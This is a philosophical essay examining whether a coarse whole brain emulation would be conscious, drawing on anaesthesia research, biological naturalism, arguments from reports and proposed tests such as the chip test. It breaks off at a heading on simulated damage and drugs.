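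In this case, the most awkward consequence of integrated information theory is that moving a running emulation between the company's two machines could start or end its experience without changing anything it said or, on a functional account of belief, anything it believed. The move resembles Chalmers's switch between neurons and silicon, except that it replaces the whole system at once. A supporter of the theory can therefore reply that there would be nobody on the ordinary computer to notice that the experience had gone.

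## Physical features of the brain that a coarse emulation would omit

A machine with a separate circuit for each of a person's neurons would still lack most of what is in the person's brain. It would have no neurotransmitters and no living cells, and the electric fields around its circuits would have different shapes. Scientists and philosophers have proposed each of these features as a requirement for consciousness. Leaving one out could change how the emulation behaves, only its internal processing, or only what its parts are made of.

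### Dendrites under anaesthesia

One omitted feature that experiments have linked directly to consciousness is a connection inside single cells. The large pyramidal neurons in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex, each have a long "apical" dendrite that reaches towards the brain's surface. The top of this dendrite receives feedback from the thalamus and other parts of the cortex. In an awake animal, excitation there can travel down to the cell body and make the cell fire.

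Suzuki and Larkum (2020), in *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, tested whether anaesthetics break this connection. They used light to excite the far ends of the apical dendrites in mice and recorded whether the cell bodies fired. The cell bodies fired strongly in awake mice but not under any of three anaesthetics. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* lists ketamine, isoflurane and urethane among the drugs that decouple the dendrites from the cell bodies. Suzuki and Larkum also decoupled them without an anaesthetic, either by blocking certain glutamate and acetylcholine receptors or by inactivating part of the thalamus.

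The result may explain how anaesthesia can suppress feedback signals while leaving forward signals and basic neuron function relatively unchanged. It doesn't show that decoupling alone would make an animal unconscious, because anaesthetics have other effects. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review, reports that propofol makes relay neurons in the mouse thalamus less likely to fire. High concentrations of isoflurane also turn a rat's sustained thalamic response to a whisker touch into a brief one.

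A coarse model could miss changes in the coupling between the top of a cell's dendrite and its cell body. Suppose a simplified cell fires when b + ca is at least 1, where b is the input near the cell body, a is the input at the top of the dendrite, and c is the coupling. Let c be 1 in an awake animal and 0 under anaesthesia. If a is 1.2 and b is 0, the cell fires only when the animal is awake. If b is 1.2 and a is 0, it fires in both states, so a researcher who stimulated only the cell body would see no difference between them.

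A level 4 model made of point neurons adds a and b together and omits c, the coupling. The emulation might behave normally for years and then keep talking under a simulated anaesthetic. If the coupling also varies with ordinary alertness, the error could show up much sooner. A modeller could correct it by dividing each of these cells into two compartments and adding a variable for the coupling, without representing any of the drug's molecules.

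### What a change in chemistry can show

It is tempting to infer from anaesthesia that consciousness depends on the brain's chemistry. In one sense it obviously does, just as a car engine depends on its oil. But the engine needs the oil only because it lubricates the moving parts, and a different lubricant might do just as well. Since anaesthetics change the brain's functional organization as well as its chemistry, there are two possible explanations of their effect:

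1. The chemical change alters the brain's functional organization, and the person loses consciousness because of the altered organization.
2. The person loses consciousness because of the chemical change itself, and would have done so even if the organization had stayed the same.

In 2003, Nick Bostrom endorsed the first kind of explanation in general. He claimed that neurotransmitters and other chemicals affect experience only by influencing the brain's computations (quoted in Saad 2024, *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*). Anaesthesia is consistent with this claim but doesn't establish it.

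It does give the claim some support. General anaesthetics are chemically diverse, yet several decouple the same dendrites, and a shared effect on processing would explain why such different molecules all cause unconsciousness. The researchers usually describe the effect in terms of processing too. Phillips, Bachmann and Storm (2018), in *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells*, review evidence that apical input helps a neuron amplify relevant signals, and that both the level and the content of consciousness depend on this. *Information theoretic evidence for layer- and frequency-specific changes in cortical information processing* suggests that neurons without their thalamic input can no longer combine sensory signals with the cortex's own expectations. That interpretation relies heavily on the theory that the brain works by prediction, as the paper acknowledges.

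Defenders of the biological view can accept all of this, because the processing took place in living cells every time. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment would have to change the chemistry while keeping the organization fixed, for example by replacing a neurotransmitter with another molecule that had identical effects. The person would then say the same things whether or not their experience had changed, so the result would be very hard to interpret.

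### Mandelbaum's case for a biological theory

*Everything and More* (Mandelbaum 2022) argues that a biological theory of consciousness is still a serious possibility, and that this is a reason for scepticism about whole brain emulation. Mandelbaum begins with neuromodulators such as serotonin, dopamine and histamine, which a connectome leaves out. In the worm *C. elegans* they affect every neuron and synapse. They can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can also quickly make a person calm, sleepy or excited, probably without changing the brain's wiring. Mandelbaum finds it implausible that these chemicals could change the basic function of every neuron without affecting any feature of the mind.

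These features clearly affect the mind, but they might do so only by changing how neurons respond. If so, a model could represent their effects with extra variables. Mandelbaum recognizes this possibility, which he calls subneural functionalism, and thinks it may be the best response for functionalists. He also thinks it would make emulation much less attractive, because engineers would have to collect far more information.

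He also presents two arguments from Ned Block. The first starts from the explanatory gap, the fact that nobody understands how an objective state of the brain could be a subjective experience. Block thinks this favours the biological theory, because functional theories can't explain why the gap exists. Mandelbaum doesn't see how it helps, since the biological theory seems to have the same problem.

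Block's second argument uses an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. When asked to report as many letters as possible, they managed only three or four of the twelve. But they could report three or four letters from any one row if it was cued after the letters had vanished. Block concludes that people consciously see all twelve letters but can access only a few of them. If so, global workspace theory is wrong that consciousness consists in being available for report and reasoning, and Block thinks that only a biological theory can explain the extra experience.

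Even if Block is right that people experience all the letters, the unreported letters still have a functional role, because the visual system must hold them long enough for the cue to select them. A functionalist could identify the experience with that short-lived store instead of the global workspace. An emulation that reproduced the visual system in enough detail would have the same store and get the same scores in Sperling's experiment. So the argument counts against some functional theories but gives no particular reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious.

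Mandelbaum worries that an emulation without feelings might not want anything, since desire seems to involve feeling a certain way. It would then do nothing on its own, and might not even have beliefs. But if the model reproduces the neural activity that makes a thirsty person reach for a glass, the emulation will reach for one too. So either this kind of motivation doesn't require feeling, or the model has left out a physical process that motivation depends on, in which case people would soon notice that something was wrong. Mandelbaum does not claim that the biological theory is true, and calls it extremely underspecified.

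### Electric fields

When many neurons are active together, their currents create a weak electric field in the surrounding fluid. This field slightly changes the voltage of nearby neurons, including those that share no synapse. Neuroscientists call this effect ephaptic coupling.

In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (2011), Costas Anastassiou and colleagues measured how electric fields affect neurons in slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than half a millivolt, whereas a resting neuron typically needs a change of 10 to 20 millivolts to fire. Even so, slow fluctuations in the field strongly influenced when the neurons fired. Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick had found a similar effect in a whole network. In *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity* (2010), they applied fields about as strong as those in a living brain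 to slices of ferret cortex that were producing a slow rhythm. The fields strengthened and synchronized the rhythm. Both experiments used slices, so it is less certain how much these fields contribute to ordinary thought.

A coarse model whose neurons interact only through synapses would get some of this timing wrong, which might change its behaviour. These errors would be less likely to cancel out than random noise, because a field pushes many neighbouring neurons in the same direction at once. A modeller could calculate the field from the currents in the model and add its effect to each neuron's voltage. This would require the positions and shapes of the cells, which a scan already records.

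Johnjoe McFadden and Susan Pockett have each proposed a field theory of consciousness, which locates conscious experience in the brain's electromagnetic field. McFadden argues that this would explain why experience is unified, since a field combines the activity of many separate neurons in one physical thing. If he is right, calculating the field correctly wouldn't make an emulation conscious, because the computer's own field would have a completely different pattern. The lack of a brain-like field would then matter for consciousness even if it affected neither the emulation's behaviour nor its processing.

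The experiments on firing do not support this claim, since a functionalist can treat the field as one more way for neurons to affect one another. In the 1950s, researchers tested Wolfgang Köhler's older theory that electric fields in the cortex form patterns corresponding to the shapes people see. Karl Lashley and his colleagues tried to short-circuit these fields by placing gold foil on a monkey's visual cortex, and Roger Sperry's group inserted metal wires and insulating plates into the visual cortex of cats. The animals could still tell visual patterns apart, which counts against the idea that the brain uses large-scale fields to recognize shapes. The result is weaker evidence about experience, because a field theorist could say that the metal changed only part of the field, or that the animals' experience changed while their performance did not.

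### Metabolism and self-maintenance

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith (2016) argues that being alive makes a large difference to how a system works. Inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The cell works by biasing this random motion, and it uses energy to maintain its structure and control what crosses its boundary. Even bacteria sense their surroundings to do this. *E. coli* compares the current level of a chemical with the level a few seconds earlier, and swims straight ahead if conditions are improving or tumbles in a random direction if they are getting worse.

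Godfrey-Smith thinks such a cell has a point of view in a richer sense than a digital camera, which senses and computes but doesn't maintain itself. In his view, experience also requires the richer kinds of sensing and action found in animals, so he doesn't conclude that bacteria feel anything.

Godfrey-Smith says that metabolism and information processing are not separate in a brain. Nitric oxide, for example, passes between neurons, glia and blood vessels, and affects how synapses change. Neurons also change a little whenever they are active, while engineers design computer parts to change as little as possible. He accepts that a computer could really perceive, learn and decide in a broad sense, but argues that it would do so in such a different way that we have no reason to expect its experience to be much like ours.

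Godfrey-Smith uses this difference to answer Chalmers's argument about switching between neurons and silicon. He argues that no silicon backup could behave exactly as living tissue does, so flipping the switch would cause sudden changes in thought and behaviour at some grain. This reply succeeds only if those changes are large enough to match the difference in experience. If the switch only delayed a few words by a millisecond while the person's experience changed from red to blue, the person would still fail to notice an enormous change.

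In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In his account, the brain continually predicts the causes of its sensory signals. Its most basic predictions concern the body, including things like heartbeat and blood chemistry, which the brain must keep within limits. Seth traces this regulation down to individual cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts, a process called autopoiesis. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a discussion of his article, he is open to the possibility that AI could be conscious if it were in some relevant sense alive.

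A modeller could give an emulation a simulated heart, hormones and variables for each neuron's energy supply. If metabolism matters because it affects signalling, these additions could correct the errors in the emulation's behaviour that come from leaving it out. They wouldn't help if consciousness requires a system that really keeps itself alive. The simulated cells might repair themselves perfectly, but the computer would still depend on its power supply and technicians, even at the finest level on the Roadmap's scale.

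It is harder to say why real self-maintenance should matter once the emulation includes all its effects on thought and behaviour. A person whose brain suddenly loses its blood supply loses normal signalling and becomes unconscious within about ten seconds, although the neurons survive for several minutes. Living neurons are therefore not enough for consciousness. This doesn't prove that signalling is enough without life, but a defender of Seth's view has to explain what life adds.

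### Computers that use molecular motion

*Minds, machines, and molecules* accepts for the sake of argument that experience requires the low-level activities Godfrey-Smith describes, but replies that some machines already have them. It identifies the activities' tiny scale, context and randomness as important features. Brownian computers have comparable features. In these computers, random collisions push molecules backwards and forwards through the steps of a computation, and a small input of energy makes them move forwards more often than back. The paper concludes that AI built from molecular machines could be a candidate for sentience.

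This is a good reply to anyone who thinks those three features are enough. However, Godfrey-Smith also emphasizes self-maintenance, and a Brownian computer need not repair itself or control its boundary. If engineers ran a level 4 emulation on one, the machine would work by random molecular motion, but this motion would have no more to do with the emulated person's thoughts than the movement of electrons does in an ordinary computer. In a brain, the same molecular processes keep a neuron alive and help determine how it responds. If that combination is what matters, engineers would have to build it into the machine, not just run the program on molecular hardware.

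The disagreement may be small in practice. Godfrey-Smith doesn't insist on particular molecules and allows that an artificial system might realize living activity. Neither view gives much reason to think that a coarse emulation on ordinary chips would be conscious.

### From electrical signals to chemical ones and back

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block argues that a different feature, the brain's electrochemical signaling, might be necessary for consciousness. A signal usually travels along a neuron electrically, crosses a synapse as a chemical, and becomes electrical again in the next cell.

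Defenders of most theories of consciousness describe a role, such as broadcasting information, and assume that any mechanism that fills it is enough for consciousness. Block thinks they haven't justified this assumption.

Block does not claim that the material itself matters. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he says neurons might be able to use different ions, or perhaps even work in silicon, if the mechanism were similar enough. He also says he has no strong evidence for a biological condition on consciousness and considers it only "equally plausible".

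His paper offers some evidence from evolution. Comb jellies may belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree, and their nervous systems are almost entirely electrical, with chemical synapses only where they meet the senses. The animals that people consider plausible candidates for consciousness, from insects to mammals, all have electrochemical nervous systems. Perhaps chemical signalling made consciousness possible.

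Chemical synapses may simply have made nervous systems more capable. They are good for learning and for inhibiting other neurons, and these abilities would help an animal develop complex behaviour whether or not they had any special connection to experience. Block considers this explanation and leaves the question open. Comb jellies also differ from insects and mammals in many other ways, and nobody knows that comb jellies aren't conscious.

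Block also makes a simpler argument. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* quotes him as saying that the only systems we are sure are sentient rely mainly on electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to think this unimportant. But those systems share many other features, including cells, DNA, a common evolutionary history and nervous systems with similar functional organizations. We can't tell which of these shared features matter by looking only at animals.

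A coarse emulation doesn't have to convert electrical signals into chemical ones to record that a spike in one neuron made another more likely to fire. Block's proposal counts against such an emulation only if the conversion contributes something besides its effects on firing and learning. On Pelczar's reading, Block differs from Cao in thinking that biology may contribute something that isn't functional at all. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, asks what that contribution would be. Any realizer also has causes and effects, so describing one in more detail seems to lead to another role at a lower level. Block answers that this can't go on forever, because at some level we reach processes that aren't computations. But he hasn't identified which process matters or why, and he accepts that explaining why biology is crucial, if it is, would take a breakthrough.

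### Quantum processes

Some theories claim that consciousness depends on large-scale quantum states in the brain, not just on the quantum mechanics underlying all chemistry. The best known comes from Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, who locate these states in microtubules, the protein tubes that help support neurons and transport materials inside them.

The main objection is that the brain is warm and wet, so delicate quantum states should be destroyed almost immediately. Max Tegmark (2000) calculated in *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* that they would last at most about 10^-13 seconds, whereas neurons work over milliseconds. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his assumptions and estimated times of up to 10^-4 seconds, which is still only a tenth of a millisecond.

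Michael Wiest's group reported that rats given a drug that stabilizes microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under isoflurane. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. But microtubules also have non-quantum functions in neurons, so the result is very indirect evidence for a quantum theory of consciousness. A coarse model might need to include only their effect on signalling.

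We don't need quantum processing to explain what people can do. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel points out that quantum computers are good at tasks such as factoring very large numbers, which people can't do efficiently. He calls quantum theories of consciousness speculative but doesn't rule them out.

### Two forms of biological naturalism

Schwitzgebel distinguishes two views among people who think consciousness needs biology. The first is that ordinary computers can't achieve some important ability or broad kind of cognitive organization that consciousness requires. The second is that computers could achieve all of this and still have no experience, because consciousness also depends on low-level processes that they lack.

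The first form implies that a coarse emulation would fail noticeably. A defender has to name an ability that is necessary for consciousness and show that ordinary computers can't realistically achieve it. Schwitzgebel doubts that this will be easy. The leading scientific candidates include a global workspace, self-monitoring and the integration of large amounts of information, and computers seem able in principle to implement all three. If frogs are conscious, the defender must also say that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's abilities.

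The second form allows an emulation to do everything the person does. Schwitzgebel thinks this makes consciousness oddly irrelevant to psychology. Two creatures could both learn, talk about themselves and give up small gains for long-term goals, yet only one would have experiences. He also repeats his Copernican argument against tying consciousness to a single material. He grants that a computer chip might be too different from a brain, but says that someone who accepts some changes of material and rejects others must explain where the line falls.

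Schwitzgebel reads Godfrey-Smith as holding the first view, Searle as holding the second, and Block as exploring both, though he says their positions are often ambiguous. Godfrey-Smith's 2016 paper seems to fit the second view at least as well as the first. Godfrey-Smith grants that computers can perceive and learn in a coarse sense, and thinks that fine-grained activities make the difference. But he regards these activities as functional, so the second view need not be about materials.

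### Saad's biological requirement

Saad asks which claim about biology would decide whether a machine could be conscious. The familiar claim that every experience is identical to a biological state would rule out machine consciousness, but so would several weaker claims.

| View | Why a non-biological machine could not be conscious |
|---|---|
| Biological reductionism | Every experience is a biological state |
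| Biological supervenience | Every experience has a wholly biological basis, even if it is not identical with that basis |
| Hybrid view | The basis is partly biological, as it would be if consciousness required broadcasting by neurons in particular |
| Tethered view | The basis is functional, but under the laws of nature only a living brain can produce it |

Refuting the first view would therefore leave the other three. Saad proposes to focus on what they have in common, the claim that under the actual laws of nature, having an experience requires having a biological state. He calls this the biological requirement. He offers it as a way to sort evidence, since a finding that links consciousness to biology counts against conscious machines mainly to the extent that it supports the requirement. He doesn't argue that the requirement is true.

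The requirement excludes a good deal when applied to the features above. The finding that anaesthetics decouple dendrites is weak evidence, because a machine could have the same coupling. The discovery that an exact functional substitute for a neurotransmitter abolished experience would be strong evidence, if anyone could establish it.

Saad admits that the requirement is an imperfect guide. In one of his examples, scientists find that consciousness needs a special kind of feedback. Among the systems that might be conscious, only brains and machines that emulate them have it. This finding would suggest a close link between consciousness and biology, but it would also make a conscious emulation more likely.

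The biological requirement also concerns only whether a system has any experience. Saad mentions the idea that functional organization determines the structure of experience, such as which colours look alike, while something else determines its particular qualities. If biology produced those qualities in humans and silicon could produce different ones, the requirement would be false and an emulation could be conscious, though it might see blue where the original person saw red.

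## What reports and tests could reveal about an emulation

Suppose engineers emulate a woman's brain at level 4, and the emulation complains of toothache and wonders why red looks the way it does. If experience depends on something the model omits and can talk without, the emulation would say these things without feeling anything. Its statements could still be evidence, because a model that lacked the causes of such talk would probably not produce it.

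### Why people talk about experience

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the forum LessWrong, argued from reports in a series of blog posts about zombies in 2008. He was attacking the view that an exact physical duplicate of a person could lack experience. The duplicate would write the same papers about the mystery of consciousness, so on that view consciousness would play no part in causing anyone to write them. Yudkowsky found this absurd, and he extended the argument to brains with artificial neurons. Applied to emulation, it runs as follows:

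1. People talk about experience because they have it.
2. In a human brain, the causes of this talk act through the firing of neurons.
3. An emulation that reproduces the firing reproduces those causes.
4. So the emulation has experience.

Defenders add that if some finer detail never changes which neurons fire, it can't affect what anyone says, so it can't be what people are talking about when they say they're conscious.

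A more careful version appears in the comments on *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?*, a LessWrong post. One commenter, evidently Yudkowsky since another reader calls him "EY", wants engineers to make two checks. First, they should compare small emulated parts, such as pieces of a synapse, with real ones and find no detectable difference in behaviour. The parts have to be small because a whole brain never repeats itself exactly enough for such a comparison. Second, the emulated person should report no inner change when asked. If both checks succeed, he thinks the chance that the emulation lacks experience is negligible.

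He wants both checks because each covers a weakness in the other. A program designed only to talk like a conscious person might do so for the wrong reasons. A faithful model of synapses might omit some small property that the whole brain needs, but he would then expect the emulation to have endless seizures or stop talking about consciousness. He thinks it wildly improbable that the omission would remove the original cause of that talk and also supply a new cause with the same effects.

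An opponent in the same discussion accepts that experience causes human talk about experience but denies that we can infer anything from this about the emulation. A functional duplicate talks like the original by definition, so it will call tomatoes red however they look to it. The opponent compares it to a dialysis machine, which cleans blood without nephrons, the filtering units of a kidney. We can't conclude from this that nephrons do nothing in a kidney. Likewise, experience may cause the talk in a person while something else causes it in the emulation.

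A defender answers that engineers designed the dialysis machine to replace what nephrons do. If they had copied a kidney part by part and accidentally left out the nephrons, the copy wouldn't work. This is a good answer if the emulation lacks a part. But a level 4 model contains numbers for properties such as thresholds and synaptic strengths, and these numbers replace whatever sets those properties in a brain. In the earlier example of a cell with a hidden threshold, a number replaced a chemical. Even if experience depended on that chemical, the number would produce the same firing and the same speech.

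The dispute is therefore about step 3. "The firing" can mean a pattern that many materials could carry, or the physical events that carry it in a human brain. An emulation reproduces only the pattern. If experience is the pattern, the emulation has it. If experience is a physical process that carries or shapes the pattern, it causes what people say, as in step 1, but something else causes what the emulation says. Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, gives the example of two computers, one electrical and one hydraulic, that perform the same computations. Fluid causes the hydraulic computer's answers, but it would be a mistake to infer from the electrical computer's matching answers that it also contains fluid.

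The argument from reports is strong against the view that experience has no effects, but an identity theorist can accept steps 1 and 2 and reject step 3. The drawback is that the identity theorist must then say that an unfeeling substitute could have prompted all the same words about how pain feels, whereas most people think they call pain awful because it feels awful.

### What the builders used to fit the model

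A system's talk about experience is better evidence of consciousness if nobody built the system to produce that talk. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI and Consciousness*, worries that AI systems may only mimic the outward signs of consciousness, and gives the viceroy butterfly as an example of mimicry. The viceroy's wings keep predators away by resembling those of the toxic monarch. A viceroy may still be toxic, but someone who knows about the mimicry would need evidence other than its wings to conclude that.

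A language model such as GPT-3 is a mimic in this sense, because its makers trained it to produce human-like text. Its remarks about feelings are therefore weak evidence that it has any. A calculator gives the same answers as a person but is not a mimic, because its makers designed it to do arithmetic, not to resemble anyone.

An emulation built only from a scan copies the brain's structure rather than mimicking the person's speech, and whatever it says results from running that copy. If it talks about experience though nobody fitted it to do so, the level of detail its builders kept must be sufficient to produce that talk. A language model trained on the person's diary couldn't provide this evidence, because it would have been fitted to the person's own words.

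Real engineers might find it hard to avoid biasing the evidence, because they would have to estimate many of the model's values. If they adjusted their estimates until the emulation described its feelings as the person used to, they would be training it to give those reports. The right output could then come from the wrong values, as with the simulated crab circuits. A careful team would fit the model to recordings of small circuits and fix its values before asking it about its experience.

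The scan also copies memories, including memories of conversations about feelings. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests that memories of consciousness might be enough to generate new remarks about it. Unfamiliar experiences would therefore make a better test. The team could show the emulation an optical illusion that the woman had never seen and compare its description with other people's. A good description couldn't come from memory alone, although it could still come from visual processing without consciousness.

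### An update with illustrative numbers

Suppose an observer considers three hypotheses before anyone runs the emulation:

- **Retained level.** The detail that the model keeps is enough to fix experience.
- **Hidden detail.** Experience depends on something the model omits, and leaving it out doesn't change behaviour.
- **Visible detail.** Experience depends on something the model omits, and leaving it out does change behaviour.

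The observer gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The emulation then behaves normally in every test, including conversations about its experience. The chance of this is 0.9 rather than 1 under either of the first two hypotheses, because an unrelated scanning error could still spoil its behaviour. Under the visible-detail hypothesis it is 0.1, because the tests might miss the problem.

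| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of normal behaviour | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained level | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Hidden detail | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Visible detail | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The last column shows each product divided by their total, 0.74. Normal behaviour almost rules out the visible detail hypothesis, and the other two hypotheses share the probability it loses. The odds of retained level to hidden detail remain five to three after the tests, because normal behaviour was equally likely under both.

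More conversation wouldn't change those odds. Even if the observer ruled out visible detail completely, the probability of retained level would rise only to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Abnormal behaviour would be more informative. If the emulation failed the tests, the probability of visible detail would rise from 0.2 to about 0.69, and the engineers would know to look for something they had left out.

The argument from reports affects the probabilities an observer assigns before the tests. Someone who finds it convincing will think hidden detail unlikely and might start with 0.75 for retained level, 0.05 for hidden detail and 0.2 for visible detail. After the same tests, this person's probability for retained level rises to about 0.91. The two observers could agree about everything the emulation did and still disagree about whether it was conscious. To settle their disagreement, they would need an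 observation that is more likely under one of the two leading hypotheses than under the other.

### Commander Data and the harder problem

Block doubts that anyone can yet say what such an observation would be. He calls this the harder problem of consciousness, as distinct from the hard problem of explaining why a brain state feels the way it does. His example is Commander Data, an android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In Block's version, Data's states have all the causes and effects that common sense attributes to human mental states, so his pain makes him moan, but he is fundamentally different from a human physically.

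Block thinks that Data's similarity to us is a reason to believe he is conscious, but that further discoveries could cancel it. If the state that played the role of pain in Data turned out to be the one that regulates the pituitary gland in humans, his moans would be much weaker evidence of pain, because that state is unconscious in us. Block then stipulates that nothing like this is true of Data, who works in a fundamentally different way from us. Once we know about that difference, his behaviour no longer gives us rational grounds to believe he is conscious, but the difference doesn't give us rational grounds to believe he is unconscious either. Block says we have no conception of what would provide such grounds, though he allows that we might acquire one.

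Scientists studying consciousness can only start from humans and animals with similar nervous systems. Suppose they discover that human consciousness is a certain kind of oscillation. They could look for the same oscillation in a silicon creature. If they didn't find it, the creature might be unconscious, or it might be conscious in some other way. To tell which, they would need a theory based partly on creatures of that kind, and they couldn't develop one without already knowing whether such creatures were conscious.

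Searle suggested to Block that the question is empirical because someone who was the machine would know the answer. Block replies that this doesn't make it testable in any ordinary sense. If a volunteer ran as an emulation for a week and engineers then wrote the week's memories back into her brain, she might sincerely remember vivid experience. But an emulation with no experience would have stored the same memories.

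The philosopher Brian McLaughlin objects that we care about behaviour mainly as a sign of physical similarity. People readily attribute consciousness to babies, who behave very differently from adults, but they would have little reason to attribute it to a robot that behaved exactly like a baby. They are also confident that a paralysed person with Alzheimer's has sensations. McLaughlin concludes that if Data is physically unlike us in the relevant ways, we should judge that he isn't conscious. Block answers that Data does share some physical properties with us, if we describe them abstractly enough, and that McLaughlin hasn't shown that those aren't the relevant ones.

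An emulation would be a more promising candidate for consciousness than Data because it shares much more of our organization. Block criticizes the idea that pain is just its common-sense role by imagining that pain turns out to make sounds seem higher in pitch, which that role wouldn't explain. An accurate level 4 emulation would reproduce this effect along with the familiar ones, so Block's criticism is weaker against the view that pain is a pattern of organization at the level of neurons. But his problem remains for everything the emulation doesn't share with us.

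### Prinz on which level matters

The philosopher Jesse Prinz reached a similar conclusion in 2003, although he has a detailed theory of human consciousness. According to Chin, in *Artificial Consciousness*, Prinz thinks that people become conscious of what they perceive when attention makes it available to working memory. He describes this process in terms of psychology, computation and brain circuits. But he doesn't think his theory, or any other, can show whether the biology is essential.

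Scientists would normally answer such a question by looking for what Prinz calls "difference-makers". They would change the processes at one level, keep the other levels constant and see whether conscious behaviour changes. To test the biology, they would replace neurons with chips while keeping the psychology and the computation the same. But keeping those the same guarantees the same behaviour, so the experiment would have the same result whether or not biology matters to experience. Prinz concludes that "we must remain agnostic about artificial experience", even if our theories of human consciousness succeed by their own standards.

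Chin thinks Prinz understates the problem. Scientists often accept an identity because it explains more than its rivals do. In Block's example, if water is H₂O, the way the molecules bond explains why ice floats, whereas a mere correlation between water and H₂O would leave part of this unexplained. One might hope to identify experience in the same way, either with a neural structure or with a more abstract one that neurons and chips can share.

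Chin argues that neither identifying experience with the neural structure nor identifying it with the abstract structure gives a simpler explanation. Either way, scientists need the abstract structure to explain why people with chips behave like everyone else, and the neural structure to explain how human brains realize the abstract one. Both structures accompany experience in every ordinary human.

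Chin suggests that consciousness researchers name two kinds of state and study both, instead of choosing between them. Biologists do something similar with species, which they define by interbreeding, ancestry or ecological role, depending on their research. Naming two kinds of state would prevent some misunderstandings, but it wouldn't help someone who is deciding whether to pay for an emulation and wants to know if it will feel anything. Chin accepts that we would still have to work out what the new categories mean for subjective experience.

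### Chillies, fuel gauges and mousetraps

Mckilliam, in *Do Mechanisms Matter for Inferences About Consciousness?*, is more hopeful about gathering evidence, but argues that a very different mechanism would make an emulation's behaviour worthless as evidence of experience, though it wouldn't be evidence that experience is absent. We infer that other people have experiences by analogy with ourselves, and Mckilliam thinks such an inference needs a mechanism that makes the cases alike. If one chilli from a bush is hot, the others probably are too, because they grew on the same plant in the same conditions. If we then learn that someone has grafted a different variety onto the bush, we lose this reason to expect the others to be hot, but we have no new reason to think they are mild.

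A system can be made of a different material without having a profoundly different mechanism. Mckilliam suggests asking whether the parts of a model of human processing correspond, at least roughly, to real parts and activities in the other system. A spring-loaded mousetrap has one part that detects the mouse and another that holds it. So does a trap made from a beer can that spins when a mouse climbs on it and tips the mouse into a bucket. A sheet of glue catches mice without a detector, so the same model doesn't fit it. By this criterion, a model of human processing doesn't fit Block's machine either, since the machine looks up its answers.

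An emulation with a circuit for each neuron would easily meet the criterion. Whether an ordinary computer meets it depends on whether the numbers in its memory count as parts, and people who disagree about simulated brains also disagree about that.

Mckilliam proposes a way to find out whether this much similarity is enough or whether neural detail matters too. In a masking experiment, researchers show people a picture and then quickly show something else, so that the brain registers the first picture but the person doesn't consciously see it. Several abilities seem to depend on conscious perception and decline together under masking, including overriding the influence of a misleading cue, learning quickly that a pattern has reversed, and combining information from different senses. Researchers could ask what kind of model best explains why these abilities vary together. Neural detail is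 probably important if the best explanation includes it, but may be inessential if a purely cognitive model explains the pattern best.

This could help engineers choose a grain for an emulation. For example, if the link between a neuron's upper dendrite and its cell body explained the pattern, a model without that link would be suspect. But Mckilliam recognizes that finer models may explain more abilities simply because they are finer. The method is also little help with the hidden-detail hypothesis, because a feature that makes no difference to any ability won't improve an explanation of those abilities, even if experience depends on it.

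### Four tests beyond conversation

Besides talking to an emulation, researchers could test parts of the model in a living brain, switch those parts on and off, or give the emulation simulated drugs and injuries. They could also use a theory of consciousness to interpret its internal workings. What these tests can detect depends on whether the detail left out of the emulation affects behaviour, affects only internal processing, or concerns only what the parts are made of.

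| Test | Affects behaviour | Affects only internal processing | Concerns only the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip test | Yes, if the patient notices the effect | No | No |
| Reversible replacement | Yes, including small effects | No | No |
| Simulated drugs or damage | Yes, including effects that appear only in unusual conditions | Sometimes | No |
| Theory confirmed in humans | Yes, if the theory covers it | Yes, if the theory says which processing matters | Not from human evidence alone |

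The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes the chip test in *Artificial You* (2019). In the test, surgeons put a chip in place of a part of a patient's brain that supports consciousness, then ask the patient whether anything is missing. If the patient reports that half of the visual field has disappeared, the chip has failed. If every chip of that type fails, we have some reason to doubt that such chips can support experience.

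David Udell and Schwitzgebel replied in 2021 that the test has an "audience problem". The people who most want it doubt that the right functions are enough for experience. They should also doubt a patient with a chip who says everything seems normal, just as they should doubt Joe in Chalmers's thought experiment. Anyone who would trust the patient probably had fewer doubts to begin with.

A report that something is missing is also hard to interpret, because it may only reflect an engineering fault that makes the chip send the wrong signals to the rest of the brain. A patient whose chip sends exactly the right signals won't report a loss, so the test can't show that a functionally perfect chip lacks experience. It could still help the builders of an emulation find faults. If a chip running a level 4 model of the visual cortex made colours look washed out, they would know that the model needed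 more work.

### Switching a chip on and off

Surgeons could also install a switch between the chip and the original tissue, as in Chalmers's dancing qualia argument. The patient could then try many times to tell which was active without being told. Someone who is guessing has about a 2 per cent chance of being right in at least 15 of 20 trials, so a score that high would be good evidence that the chip makes a difference. This test could reveal differences too small for the patient to mention in conversation.

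If the patient did no better than chance, the result would be much less informative about experience. It would suggest that the chip sends the rest of the brain almost the same signals as the original tissue did, but Chalmers and his critics would still disagree about whether the patient's experience had changed without the patient noticing.

### Simulated damage and drugs

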